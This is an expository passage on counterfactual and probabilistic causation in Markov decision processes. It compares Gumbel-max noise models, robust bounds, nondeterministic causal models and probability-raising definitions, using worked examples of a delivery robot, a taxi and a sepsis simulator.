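Suppose a simulator draws U uniformly between 0 and 1. It divides that interval into one segment per state, in a listed order, with each segment's length equal to the state's probability, and moves the agent to the state whose segment contains U. The agent reached state 2, so U lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, state 1 has no segment and state 2 occupies the interval from 0 to 0.25, so U falls in the segment of whichever state comes next in the list. The agent would certainly have reached state 3 if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and state 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, even though both simulators have exactly the transition probabilities in the table.

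The same problem arises with continuous states. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial in which the health scores of patients on dose t are normally distributed with mean 10 sin(πt/14) and standard deviation 1. The mean is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5. If patients keep the same rank at both doses, she would have scored about 6.9 at dose 6. If the ranks reverse, so that those who do worst at dose 4 do best at dose 6, she would have scored about 12.6. No result from the trial could distinguish these two models.

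De Lara concludes that such assumptions are a choice and that analysts should state them separately from the part of the model they can test. The analyst first fixes the probabilities of the outcomes under each action, then chooses a joint distribution that links them. For the robot, this means choosing the single number x. The statistician Philip Dawid went further in 2000, calling untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and advising researchers to restrict causal analysis to interventions. De Lara replies that definitions of harm, credit and individual fairness depend on counterfactuals, so a clear way to state them is useful.

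### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag chose a noise model by asking which counterfactuals seem reasonable. In their four-state example, the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. It would be odd if switching to that action moved the agent from state 2 to state 3. They exclude such results with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let pⱼ be the probability of next state j under the action taken, and p′ⱼ its probability under the alternative, and suppose the agent reached state i. The condition states that, for every other state j,

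if p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ, then the counterfactual probability of reaching j is 0.

So the outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In the example, the factors are 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. The agent would therefore have stayed in state 2 or moved to state 4.

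The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible next state j a score, log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is the state's probability in the MDP, and the agent moves to the state with the highest score. The gⱼ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, which can be generated as −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. State j then has the highest score with probability exactly pⱼ. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst draws many sets of noise, keeps those in which the observed state has the highest score, replaces the probabilities with those of the other action, and finds the state that now has the highest score in each set.

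To see why the model is stable, suppose the action taken leads to state i and the alternative, with the same noise, would lead to state j. Then log pᵢ + gᵢ > log pⱼ + gⱼ, and log p′ᵢ + gᵢ < log p′ⱼ + gⱼ. Subtracting the first inequality from the second cancels the noise and leaves p′ᵢ/pᵢ < p′ⱼ/pⱼ, which is what stability requires whenever the outcome changes. In the four-state example, the model puts the agent in state 2 with probability 10/13, or about 0.77, and in state 4 with probability 3/13.

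The model is stable, can reproduce any set of discrete transition probabilities, and is easy to sample from. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other stable model that was equally general. Tsirtsis and colleagues adopted it to make their counterfactual probabilities well defined, and many later papers on MDPs have done the same.

For the robot, the model gives a PN of 2/3. On the ramp, the robot falls if the noise for falling exceeds the noise for arriving by more than log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In the corridor, the difference has to be more than log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. So in every context where the robot would fall in the corridor, it would also fall on the ramp. This is the loose-parcel model with x = 0.1. Oberst and Sontag prove that when there are two actions and two outcomes, stability always implies what Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, which for the robot means that taking the ramp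 never prevents a fall. Under monotonicity, PN is exactly (p − r)/p.

Whether taking the ramp ever prevents a fall depends on the floors and parcels, and the cleaner example shows that it could well do so. In the taxi example, the Gumbel-max model also assumes that distant traffic jams are independent, although nobody may have considered whether they are. It gives every next state its own noise, so a jam in one street carries no information about streets whose squares the taxi could not have reached on that move, and the probability of a jam there stays at 0.1.

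Oberst and Sontag state that data cannot distinguish their model from any other that reproduces the same probabilities. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, used simulated data to show how much the choice of model can matter. They generated outcomes in three ordered categories by adding noise to an underlying score and cutting the result at two thresholds. They fitted two models, one with Gumbel-max noise and one with the correct kind of noise, and measured errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. With 500 training samples, the Gumbel-max model's error was 0.078 for the ordinary outcome probabilities and 0.231 for the counterfactual ones. The correct model's errors were 0.045 and 0.068. As the training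 set grew from 100 samples to 1,000, the Gumbel-max model's fit to the ordinary probabilities kept improving, but its counterfactual error levelled off between 0.21 and 0.24.

The opposite mistake, imposing an order on categories that have none, was easier to detect because it raised the error in the ordinary probabilities from 0.030 to 0.184. Sinnott and colleagues recommend choosing the noise model by whether the outcomes have an order, which people usually know in advance. This would matter for a robot that can arrive safely, stumble or fall. With only two outcomes, their two noise models give the same answer, 2/3, so their advice does not help an engineer decide whether the floor or the parcel was to blame.

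Even a disputable noise model can help find faults in a policy, which was Oberst and Sontag's purpose. They simulated 1,000 hospital patients with sepsis under a nearly optimal treatment policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes, and learned an MDP and a new policy from what remained. A discharge counted as 1 and a death as −1. Over 100 repetitions, the old policy averaged 0.31. The learned MDP predicted 0.81 for the new policy, which actually averaged −0.27. The counterfactual estimates were similarly optimistic, since they used the same faulty MDP, but they identified particular patients for a doctor to review. In about a tenth of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, so a doctor with the full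 chart could see that the MDP was missing something.

### Bounding over every compatible model

The alternative to choosing one noise model is to calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all the models that fit. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for MDPs. They start from canonical models, which Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim introduced in 2022. In a canonical model of an MDP, each value u of the noise stands for one complete rule that assigns a next state to every combination of state and action. Choosing a model then means choosing a probability θᵤ for each rule. The θᵤ must sum to 1, and for every s, a and s′ the rules that lead from s to s′ under a must have a total probability of P(s′ | s, a). Within these constraints, a linear program finds the smallest and largest possible values of

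Qₜ(s′ | s, a) = (total θᵤ of the rules that give both the observed transition and the counterfactual one) / P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The robot's fork has two actions and two outcomes, so there are 2² = 4 rules, which are the four kinds of context in the table above. In general, an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |S|^(|S| × |A|) rules. For the taxi, with 93 states and, say, four actions, this number has 733 digits, so no computer could list the rules.

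Lally and colleagues prove that the program nevertheless has a simple solution. The bounds for a state and action depend only on their own transition probabilities and on those of the observed state and action, because one can always fill in the rest of each rule without disturbing these. Let p be the probability of the observed transition and q the ordinary probability of the counterfactual one. Two events with these probabilities must overlap by at least p + q − 1 and can overlap by at most the smaller of p and q. Dividing by p gives

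max(0, (p + q − 1) / p) ≤ Qₜ ≤ min(1, q / p).

For the robot's arrival by the corridor, p is 0.3 and q is 0.9, so the range is again 2/3 to 1.

Such ranges are often wide, and they become wider still when an analyst combines them over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, applied to the observed transition. The other, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, has two parts:

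- The next state that occurred cannot be less likely in the counterfactual MDP than in the original one, whatever the state and action.
- A next state that could have followed the observed state and action, but didn't, cannot be more likely in the counterfactual MDP than in the original one.

Counterfactual monotonicity is a different condition from Tian and Pearl's monotonicity. An example with three states, A, B and C, shows why Lally and colleagues want it. From A, the agent moves to A, B or C with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it reached B. If it had started from B, it could have moved only to A, with probability 0.4, or to C, with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. But A and C were equally likely from A and neither occurred, so the observation gives no reason to favour C. Stability alone permits any values from 0 to 1. Counterfactual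 monotonicity allows neither probability to rise, so they stay at 0.4 and 0.6 because they must sum to 1. The Gumbel-max answer lies outside the bounds that Lally and colleagues prefer.

With both assumptions, the solution is still a set of short formulas. They apply when the counterfactual state and action share at least one possible next state with the observed state and action. Let r be the ordinary probability of the observed next state under the counterfactual state and action. For each next state, let R be 1 minus the sum of the highest probabilities of all the other next states.

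| Next state | Highest Qₜ | Lowest Qₜ |
|---|---|---|
| The one that occurred | min(p, r) / p | max(r, R) |
| One that stability excludes | 0 | 0 |
| Another that could have occurred | min(q, 1 − r) | max(0, R) |
| One that could not have occurred | min(1 − r, q / p) | max(0, R) |

For the robot, p is 0.3 and r is 0.1, so its highest counterfactual probability of falling in the corridor is 0.1/0.3, or 1/3. Stability doesn't exclude arriving, because the corridor multiplies the probability of arriving by 0.9/0.7 and that of falling by 1/3. The highest probability of arriving is therefore min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9, and the lowest is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so PN lies between 2/3 and 0.9.

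This is consistent with Oberst and Sontag's proof that stability gives exactly 2/3, because their condition covers every observation the model could produce, including a robot that took the corridor and fell. Stability then requires that this robot would also have fallen on the ramp, which rules out contexts in which only the corridor leads to a fall. Lally and colleagues apply the condition only to the transition that occurred, so such contexts remain possible.

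The upper limit of 0.9 comes from counterfactual monotonicity, which requires the probability of falling in the corridor to stay at or above 0.1 once we know that the robot fell on the ramp. The example with independent wet floors satisfies this because the probability stays at exactly 0.1. The cleaner example violates it, because a wet ramp means a dry corridor. An engineer who cannot rule out something like the cleaner should report a range of 2/3 to 1. Lally and colleagues provide formulas for such cases that do not use the extra assumptions. Neither assumption applies to the taxi in a distant part of town, because it could not have reached the same squares from there, so the probability that it would have got stuck still ranges from 0 to 1.

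Lally and colleagues used counterfactuals to predict the average return of a better policy from runs of a worse one in a grid world. The average of their bounds contained the true value, and the Gumbel-max estimate was close to it. This is not evidence for Gumbel-max counterfactuals, because any compatible model gives the correct average. For example, the counterfactual probability of falling in the corridor, averaged over all the robot's ramp runs, is x + (0.1 − x), which is 0.1 for any x.

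The main experiments compared two policies for improving on an observed run. One maximises the worst-case reward over all counterfactual MDPs within the bounds, and the other is the best policy under the Gumbel-max model. The table gives each policy's worst-case value (averaged over 100 runs), the average width of the bounds, and the time needed to build the counterfactual model.

| Environment | Worst case, robust / Gumbel-max | Width of bounds, with / without assumptions | Seconds, bounds / Gumbel-max |
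|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, p = 0.9 | 346 / 304 | 0.082 / 0.100 | 0.26 / 56 |
| Grid world, p = 0.4 (more random) | −81 / −230 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 55 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 / −85 | 0.138 / 0.140 | 688 / 2,940 |
| Frozen lake | 37 / 2.6 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 100 |
| Aircraft | −99 / −221 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 7.0 / 74 |

The robust policy maximises the worst-case reward, so it had to do at least as well as the other policy by that measure, and only the size of the gap is informative. Optimising for the worst case can also lower the average reward. On one sepsis run that ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy had a higher average reward than the robust one, although neither reliably improved on what had happened. An MDP can also leave a wide range of counterfactual probabilities possible. In the more random grid world, the typical counterfactual probability could vary by more than 0.5, even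 with both assumptions.

These bounds originally required known transition probabilities, but Lally and colleagues have since extended them to probabilities estimated from data. They also depend on the assumption that hidden noise had already determined what would have happened to the robot in the corridor. Beckers considers this assumption appropriate only if the apparent randomness reflects our ignorance.

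## When the chance is real and not hidden information

We can predict only a range for where a cannonball fired at a known angle will land, because the prediction leaves out the wind. A silver atom sent through a Stern-Gerlach apparatus, a magnet that splits a beam of atoms, hits one of two areas on a screen, and many physicists think that even complete knowledge of the atom would not determine which. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2023) uses these examples to distinguish chance that reflects ignorance from chance that belongs to the law itself. Every noise model for an MDP treats transitions like the cannonball's landing and uses what happened to infer the hidden noise, but there was no such noise to infer if the delivery robot's fall was like the atom's path.

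This objection lies behind Dawid's rejection of counterfactuals. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) quotes a version that Dawid wrote with Vanessa Didelez. They argue that if the noise stands for real attributes, anyone who measured them could predict exactly what would happen under each action, and such determinism is "out of favour as a general scientific or philosophical principle". If the noise stands for nothing real, any number that depends on it describes only the analyst's notation. Beckers accepts this criticism of the noise but thinks that counterfactuals don't need it.

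Beckers also argues that even in a deterministic world, there may be no suitable noise variable to add to a model. To use floors instead of Beckers' symbols, suppose a floor is always dry, damp or wet, and no finer description could divide these states. A robot arrives if the floor is dry, stumbles if it is damp and falls if it is wet. An engineer's model records only whether the floor is dry, so in the model, a robot on a floor that isn't dry sometimes stumbles and sometimes falls. To make the model deterministic, the engineer would have to add a variable with the values "damp" and "wet". But Beckers requires every combination of values to make sense, and this variable would split the dry state, which can't be divided, into "dry and damp" and "dry and wet".

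An obvious objection is that the engineer should have recorded all three states. Beckers replies that every known criterion for choosing variables begs the question. But the argument does not establish that the chance is real, because a better sensor would find what the engineer's model leaves out. Beckers' position is stronger for concepts such as "inflation" or "civil war", which nobody has translated into finer terms.

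### Keeping what happened and leaving the rest to chance

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) defines models in which a variable's parents, its direct causes, need not determine its value. For each setting pa of the parents, the equation for a variable X gives a set of possible values in the basic version and a distribution P(X | pa) in the probabilistic version. An MDP with a fixed policy already has this probabilistic form and needs no function f or noise Uₜ.

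To ask a counterfactual question about a run, the analyst first updates the model by what Beckers calls actualised refinement. Suppose X's parents actually had the values pa\* and X then took the value x\*. The refined distribution P\* is

P\*(x\* | pa\*) = 1, and P\*(x | pa) = P(x | pa) for every other setting pa.

The analyst then intervenes as usual. If the actual causes recur, so does the actual effect; otherwise, the original probabilities apply. In an MDP, this means Qₜ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = 1 for the transition that occurred at time t, and Qₜ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) for every other state-action pair.

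For the robot that took the ramp and fell, refinement raises the probability of falling on the ramp from 0.3 to 1 and leaves the probability of falling in the corridor at 0.1. If the robot had taken the corridor, it would have arrived with probability 0.9, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.9. In general, PN = 1 − r, where r is the probability of the outcome under the alternative action.

The deterministic models gave a range from 2/3 to 1 because the MDP does not determine how many contexts would topple the robot on both routes. In Beckers' model, nothing about a ramp run settles what would have happened in the corridor, so we learn nothing about it from the fall. A structural causal model gives the same result if each route has its own independent outcome, as in the example with independent wet floors. The justification is different here, because nobody has found that the floors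 are independent. Beckers regards the corridor's outcome on a ramp run as an artefact of the notation, and assumes independence so that it has no effect. Galhotra and Halpern proposed a similar independence assumption in 2024, and Beckers proves that the two approaches are equivalent.

This PN is an odd measure of responsibility because it no longer depends on the risk of the action taken. If the robot had taken the corridor and fallen, PN would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, even though the corridor is the safer route. If it had chosen between two identical corridors and fallen, PN would be 0.9, the same as for the ramp, even though only the ramp raises the risk. PN is high in all these cases because falls are rare enough that a second random draw would probably have avoided this one.

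The 0.9 is also the interventional probability that a robot sent down the corridor arrives. For a single decision, the counterfactual question reduces to the interventional one, which Dawid could take as a sign that the counterfactual is unnecessary.

On longer runs the two questions can have different answers. Suppose the electric taxi got stuck in traffic on its third move. If it had made a different first move but reached the same state by the third, and made the same move from there, it would have got stuck again. If it had reached the same square without its passenger, it would have been in a different state, and the probability of getting stuck would return to 0.1, although the passenger doesn't affect the traffic. A model with separate variables for position and passenger could avoid this, so here too the answer depends on the choice of variables.

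### Would the coin have come up heads?

Barbero rejects the part of Beckers' rule that preserves the actual effect. Suppose Alice tossed a coin and it came up heads. Beckers' rule implies that if she had tossed it, it would have come up heads, because both happened. Barbero treats imposing the toss as a new event, so the coin could land either way, and only variables that don't depend on the toss keep their actual values.

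Barbero defends this with a story in which the Swiss government decides to declare war on Luxembourg if a coin lands tails, and the coin lands heads. Barbero argues that anyone who used Beckers' counterfactuals to make policy would conclude that deciding by coin toss is safe. Beckers objects that Barbero has replaced a question about this toss with a prediction about the next one. Beckers also appeals to consistency, the principle in causal inference that imposing what actually happened changes nothing.

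The two rules agree about the corridor at the robot's fork but disagree about the taxi. If the taxi had made a different first move, Barbero's rule leaves open whether it would still have got stuck on the third, even if it had been in the same state and made the same move there. Beckers' rule is the better fit for an accident investigator, who is asking about a run that is over, while Barbero's suits an operator deciding what to do tomorrow.

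### Actual causes in a simplified model

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, builds a definition of actual cause on these models in three steps:

1. Dependence: Y = y counterfactually depends on X = x in a run if both happened and, in the refined model, setting X to some other value makes it possible that Y would not have been y.
2. Simplification: the analyst may remove causal links. An effect that loses a cause can then take any value that the lost cause could have given it. After the removal, the lost cause must not influence the effect by any other path, and the effect's remaining causes, at their actual values, must be enough to guarantee its actual value.
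3. Cause: X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if Y = y counterfactually depends on X = x in the original model or in one of its simplifications.

In the rock-throwing case, the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw in the original model, because Billy's rock would have hit the intact bottle if she hadn't thrown. We can remove the link from Billy's hit (BH) to the shattering (BS) because BH has no other path to BS, and Suzy's hit (SH) guaranteed the shattering whatever Billy's rock did. The equation for BS then gives BS = 1 if SH = 1, and otherwise allows BS to be 0 or 1. In this modified model, the bottle might have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is an actual cause.

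Billy's throw could become a cause in the same way only if the analyst removed the link from Suzy's hit to the shattering. The definition forbids this because BH would then be the only remaining cause of the shattering, and its actual value was 0, meaning Billy missed, which does not guarantee that the bottle breaks. Only the links from BH to BS and from Billy's throw to BH can be removed, and removing either disconnects his throw from the shattering.

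Halpern's 2015 definition gives the same verdicts by holding BH fixed at 0, whereas Beckers's definition treats the missing influence as an unknown. Beckers argues for this definition on the grounds that causal claims help people learn which model is right and that a cautious investigator cannot yet rule out the simplified models, rather than by appealing to intuitions about examples.

In the robot example, no link has to be removed. The robot might have arrived if it had taken the corridor, so taking the ramp is an actual cause of the fall, and this verdict does not depend on an unobservable context. But "might" is a weak standard, because taking the ramp would still be a cause even if 999 in 1,000 corridor runs ended in a fall. Likewise, if the robot had fallen in the corridor, choosing that safer route would be an actual cause of the fall. Beckers leaves a probabilistic version for future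 work, and without one the definition cannot distinguish these cases by degree.

### Hidden factors and chance together

Most machines probably involve both real chance and hidden information. A loose parcel, for example, may make a fall more likely without making it certain. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) allows for this with a hidden factor U. For each value u, let a be the probability of taking the action, b the probability of the outcome under that action, and c its probability under the alternative. These can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas in a deterministic model they are all 0 or 1 once U includes everything relevant. The outcomes under the two actions are independent once u is fixed. PN is then the average of a × b × (1 − c) over the values of U, divided by the probability that the action and the outcome both occur.

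The robot's policy fixes its route whatever the parcel is like, so a drops out and

PN = (0.3 − E[bc]) / 0.3,

where E[bc] is the average of b × c. Suppose that 20 per cent of parcels are loose, and that a robot with a loose parcel falls with probability 0.7 on the ramp and 0.3 in the corridor. With a secure parcel, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05. The overall probabilities are still 0.3 and 0.1. E[bc] is 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.05, so PN is about 0.83. It is below 0.9 because a fall on the ramp is evidence of a loose parcel, which would also have been a danger in the corridor.

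Watson and Beckers prove that, without further restrictions, deterministic and nondeterministic models permit the same joint distributions of the action and its two potential outcomes, so bounds that depend only on those distributions are the same for both. Real chance removes the uncertainty about the robot's PN only if nothing else is hidden. If the engineer knows nothing about the parcels, the PN can again be anywhere from 2/3 to 1.

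Nondeterministic models, however, let an analyst state assumptions that make no sense in deterministic ones. One is a margin condition, which requires every probability to be at least ε away from 0 and 1, whatever the hidden factor. Another is stochastic monotonicity, which for the robot means that the ramp never lowers the probability of falling, whatever the parcel. The table applies these assumptions to the robot.

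| Assumption | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden, all chance real | 0.9 |
| Hidden factors, no restriction | 0.67 to 1 |
| Hidden factors, fall probabilities always between 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Hidden factors, fall probabilities always between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hidden factors, ramp never lowers the probability of falling | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| No real chance, ramp never prevents a fall | 0.67 |

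The range shrinks to a single value when ε is 0.1 because the corridor's average fall probability is also 0.1. If no parcel can have a probability below the average, none can have one above it either, so nothing hidden affects the chance of a fall there. The last two rows are based on much the same intuition, that the ramp is never the safer route. With real chance, though, a robot can be unlucky in the corridor when it would have been lucky on the ramp, and PN can be as high as 0.96.

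To test the margin condition, Watson and Beckers fitted a model to census records of 48,842 people, with age influencing both education and income, and then hid age. With ε set to its true value in the fitted model, about 0.122, the width of the range for PN fell from 0.344 to 0.069. In practice nobody would know that value. The model also had only two age groups, and they acknowledge that a more detailed hidden factor would push some probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If an analyst assumes too large a margin, the bounds can exclude the right answer. The analyst can check that some model with that margin fits the data, but this doesn't establish that the true model has it.

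A narrower range can change a decision. In a trial that Watson and Beckers discuss, 49 per cent of treated patients recovered, compared with 21 per cent of untreated patients. Suppose a doctor will treat only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm, where harm means that the patient would recover only if untreated. The probability of harm then has to be below 0.14. With the observational data that Watson and Beckers add to the example, the upper bound on that probability is 0.16 without further assumptions, so the doctor can't tell whether to treat. Assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers the bound to 0.115, and the doctor would treat.

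A treatment that does nothing is the counterpart of the identical corridors. If the patient recovers with probability c with or without it, the probability of harm is c(1 − c), purely from chance. Watson and Beckers suggest that a doctor could use this figure as a baseline when deciding how much weight to give harm.

### A sepsis simulator with hidden diabetes

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applies the mixture to whole trajectories. It uses the sepsis simulator from Oberst and Sontag's work, in which a state records a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and a policy switches three treatments on or off. Rewards run from −10 for death to 10 for discharge. Diabetes affects 20 per cent of the patients and changes their transition probabilities throughout a run, but the planner cannot see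 it. The paper treats all the remaining randomness as real chance.

For each transition, the odds given the patient's diabetes status, which is hidden, can differ from the overall odds by at most a factor of Δ. If Δ is 1, the hidden factor has no effect. To choose Δ without seeing diabetes status, Lally and colleagues hid each vital sign in turn and measured how much the odds changed. They set Δ to the largest change for each state and action, which assumes that diabetes matters no more than the most influential vital sign. The planner then searched for the policy with the best worst-case value across the models that fit.

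The method was tested on ten runs of diabetic patients and ten of non-diabetic patients, under a policy that chose the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. The table gives the average gain over the observed return, first as the worst-case estimate and then as calculated for the same policy in the full model, which includes diabetes.

| Patients | Worst-case estimate | Full model |
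|---|---|---|
| Diabetic | 3.4 ± 10.9 | 7.4 ± 10.7 |
| Non-diabetic | −0.5 ± 9.1 | 5.0 ± 7.4 |

The estimates were cautious, as intended. When the planner ignored hidden factors (Δ = 1), it overestimated the values, especially for diabetic patients. But the results vary a lot, and there were few runs. The full-model gains are also counterfactual values, calculated on the assumption that the remaining chance is real. The experiment therefore tests whether the policies still work when diabetes is hidden, not whether that assumption is right.

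The method also departs from Beckers' rule when the agent repeats its real action in its real state. Beckers' rule then makes the real next state certain, whatever the hidden factor was. For each value of the hidden factor, Lally and colleagues give that certainty only a weight equal to the value's posterior probability, and the remaining weight goes to the ordinary transition probabilities. For the robot with loose and secure parcels, their formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that it would have fallen if it had taken the ramp, even though it did take the ramp and fall.

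### Telling the two readings apart

Beckers names computer programs, including AI systems, as an important class of systems in which we can establish that nothing is hidden, because we built them. One can object that the sepsis simulator is a program and does have hidden noise. Programs usually get their "random" numbers from a deterministic formula that starts from a stored number, the seed, so an engineer can save the seed, change the action and run the simulator again. The seed is hidden from any model that contains only probabilities. Beckers answers that the number generator is an implementation detail, which the intended model leaves out.

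The objection is right about what the program would do, but the result may reveal little about the robot. Suppose an engineer replays the falls on the ramp from the same seed, but sends the robot down the corridor instead. If the simulator compares one random draw with the fall probability of whichever route the robot takes, about two-thirds of the falls will become arrivals. If it makes a separate draw for each route, about nine-tenths will. The seed is useful for finding a bug in the code, but how the programmer drew the numbers matters little when judging the robot's policy.

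Outside a simulator, we can't tell from a log of routes and falls whether the chance is real, because Beckers' model gives the same observational and interventional probabilities as the deterministic ones. Further measurements can help. If a floor sensor divides the ramp runs into a group that nearly always ends in a fall and a group that hardly ever does, the 0.3 mostly reflected missing information. If the rate of falls stays near 0.3 in every group that anyone can define, real chance becomes more plausible, although we can never rule out an unmeasured cause.

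Engineers can also detect hidden factors that last. By sending the same parcels along both routes many times, they could find that those that often fall on the ramp also fall more often in the corridor, and arrive at a figure like 0.83. They would not find a cause that lasts only a moment, such as a wet patch that soon dries, by repeating the trips. A delivery robot's falls are probably more like the cannonball than the silver atom. An engineer who reports a PN of 0.9 should therefore add that it assumes the model includes everything that could have influenced the fall.

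## Causes as events that raise the probability of the outcome

The robot's two fall probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1, do not determine its probability of necessity unless the analyst adds assumptions about hidden noise or real chance. One way to avoid this problem is to set aside what would have happened on this particular run and ask only whether a fall would have been less likely without the ramp. This test is less demanding than the but-for test, and the transition probabilities are enough to apply it. Philosophers such as Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes built theories of causation on this idea. Such theories generally hold that a cause raises the probability of its effect and happens before it. *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022) turns these two principles into a definition for MDPs.

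### Strict and global causes

In this definition, a cause is a set of states. Let E be the set of states in which the outcome has happened. Runs end when they reach E, so any other state on a run comes before the outcome. Let C be a set of states outside E, each of which the agent can reach without first passing through another member of C. This requirement keeps redundant states out of C. P_π denotes probability under a policy π, which may use memory and may choose at random.

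- C is a global cause of E if P_π(reach E | reach C) > P_π(reach E) for every policy π that has some chance of reaching C.
- C is a strict cause of E if P_π(reach E | reach c before the rest of C) > P_π(reach E) for every state c in C and every policy π that has some chance of reaching c first.

Every strict cause is also a global cause, because the probability of the outcome after reaching C is a weighted average of its probabilities after reaching the individual states in C. The converse is false, as Baier and colleagues show with a small Markov chain. From its initial state, the system moves to state c₁ with probability 1/3, to c₂ with probability 1/3, and directly to the outcome with probability 1/12. Otherwise, it ends without the outcome. The outcome is certain from c₁ and has probability 1/4 from c₂, so its overall probability is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/2.

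Reaching c₁ raises the probability of the outcome from 1/2 to 1, so {c₁} is a strict cause. Reaching c₂ lowers it to 1/4, so {c₂} is not a cause. The outcome follows in 5/8 of the runs that reach either state, which is still more than 1/2, so {c₁, c₂} is a global cause. It is not a strict cause, because c₂ does not raise the probability. Baier and colleagues recommend the strict condition for finding states that an agent should avoid. The global condition is more suitable when a monitor can't distinguish c₁ from c₂, or when an investigator wants to know whether the states under one agent's control, taken together, cause the outcome.

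Some outcomes have no cause of either kind. In the simplest case, the start state leads to the outcome with certainty. The start state is then the only candidate, but every run begins there, so reaching it can't raise the outcome's probability. There is also no cause if the outcome is equally likely from every state in which the run is still going. Baier and colleagues consider this justified, because the outcome is then statistically independent of which states the run has visited. An engineer whose machine breaks down on every run might still want to know why, but this definition doesn't provide an explanation.

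### The robot that always takes the ramp

To apply the definition to the delivery robot, we need separate states for being on the ramp and being in the corridor. Suppose the robot's policy picks each route half the time. Its overall probability of falling is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, and reaching the ramp raises this to 0.3, so the ramp is a strict cause of falling in the Markov chain for this policy. But the robot in our example always takes the ramp. Its probability of falling is 0.3 both overall and once it is on the ramp, so the strict inequality fails.

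In the full MDP the ramp fails as well, because the condition must hold under every policy that can reach it. A policy that takes the ramp with probability λ leads to a fall with probability 0.1 + 0.2λ. This is below the ramp's 0.3 for every λ less than 1, but equals it when λ = 1, so under that policy reaching the ramp does not raise the probability of a fall. The corridor also fails, since its 0.1 is never above the overall probability. The fork is excluded because it is the start state. *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2024), a longer treatment of the same definition, proves that a cause of either kind exists only if some single state is a cause. The robot's falls therefore have no probability-raising cause.

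The same difficulty affects any deterministic policy. If the policy always takes action π(s) in state s, then learning that the agent took π(s) adds no information once we know that it reached s. Reaching s may raise the probability of the outcome, but under a fixed deterministic policy only chance determines whether the agent gets there. Within such a policy's Markov chain, the definition can therefore identify unlucky chance events as causes, but not bad decisions.

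Suppose again that 20 per cent of parcels are loose, and that the probability of a fall is 0.7 on the ramp and 0.3 in the corridor with a loose parcel, and 0.2 and 0.05 with a secure one. The robot starts at a loading bay and has a sensor that records whether its parcel is loose. If the robot always takes the ramp, receiving a loose parcel raises the probability of a fall from 0.3 to 0.7, so the loose parcel is a cause and the ramp is not. If a warning light comes on whenever the parcel is loose, the light and the parcel belong to the same state, and we can't use the definition to tell which of them matters.

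In this larger model, being in the corridor with a loose parcel is also a strict cause, even under every policy. The probability of a fall from that state is 0.3, which is higher than the overall fall probability of any policy that ever takes a loose parcel through the corridor. Yet the corridor was the better choice for that parcel, since the ramp would have given a fall probability of 0.7. The definition compares the fall probability in a state with the average over all of a policy's runs, not with the fall probability if the agent had acted differently.

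The opposite problem arises if the original robot mixes its routes and falls in the corridor. Taking the corridor lowered the probability of a fall, so it can't be a cause under the probability-raising definition. But some causes do lower the probability of their effects, and Luke Fenton-Glynn's definition allows for this by bringing back contingencies.

### Ways to bring the ramp back

Baier and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the inequality under every policy is demanding and often leaves an outcome without a cause. They suggest considering only policies that fit a stated pattern, which an investigator might extract from log files. This helps if the exception is a policy that the agent never follows. It makes the problem worse for the robot, because the only policy that fits the log is the exception, the one that always takes the ramp.

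Another option is to drop the comparison with the overall probability and require only that the outcome's probability after the cause be at least some threshold p. An earlier definition for Markov chains, which Baier and colleagues discuss, does this. With p = 0.3, the ramp would count as a cause, but so would the fork, where the robot starts every run.

A third method tests whether action α itself, taken in state s, raises the probability of the outcome. The analyst makes two copies of the MDP, one in which α is the only action available in s and one in which every action except α is available. A new start state leads to s in each copy with probability 1/2. The action is a cause if reaching s in the first copy raises the probability of the outcome under every policy. For the robot, the overall probability in the combined model is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, and entering the copy with the ramp raises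 it to 0.3, so the ramp is now a cause, whatever the robot's own policy was.

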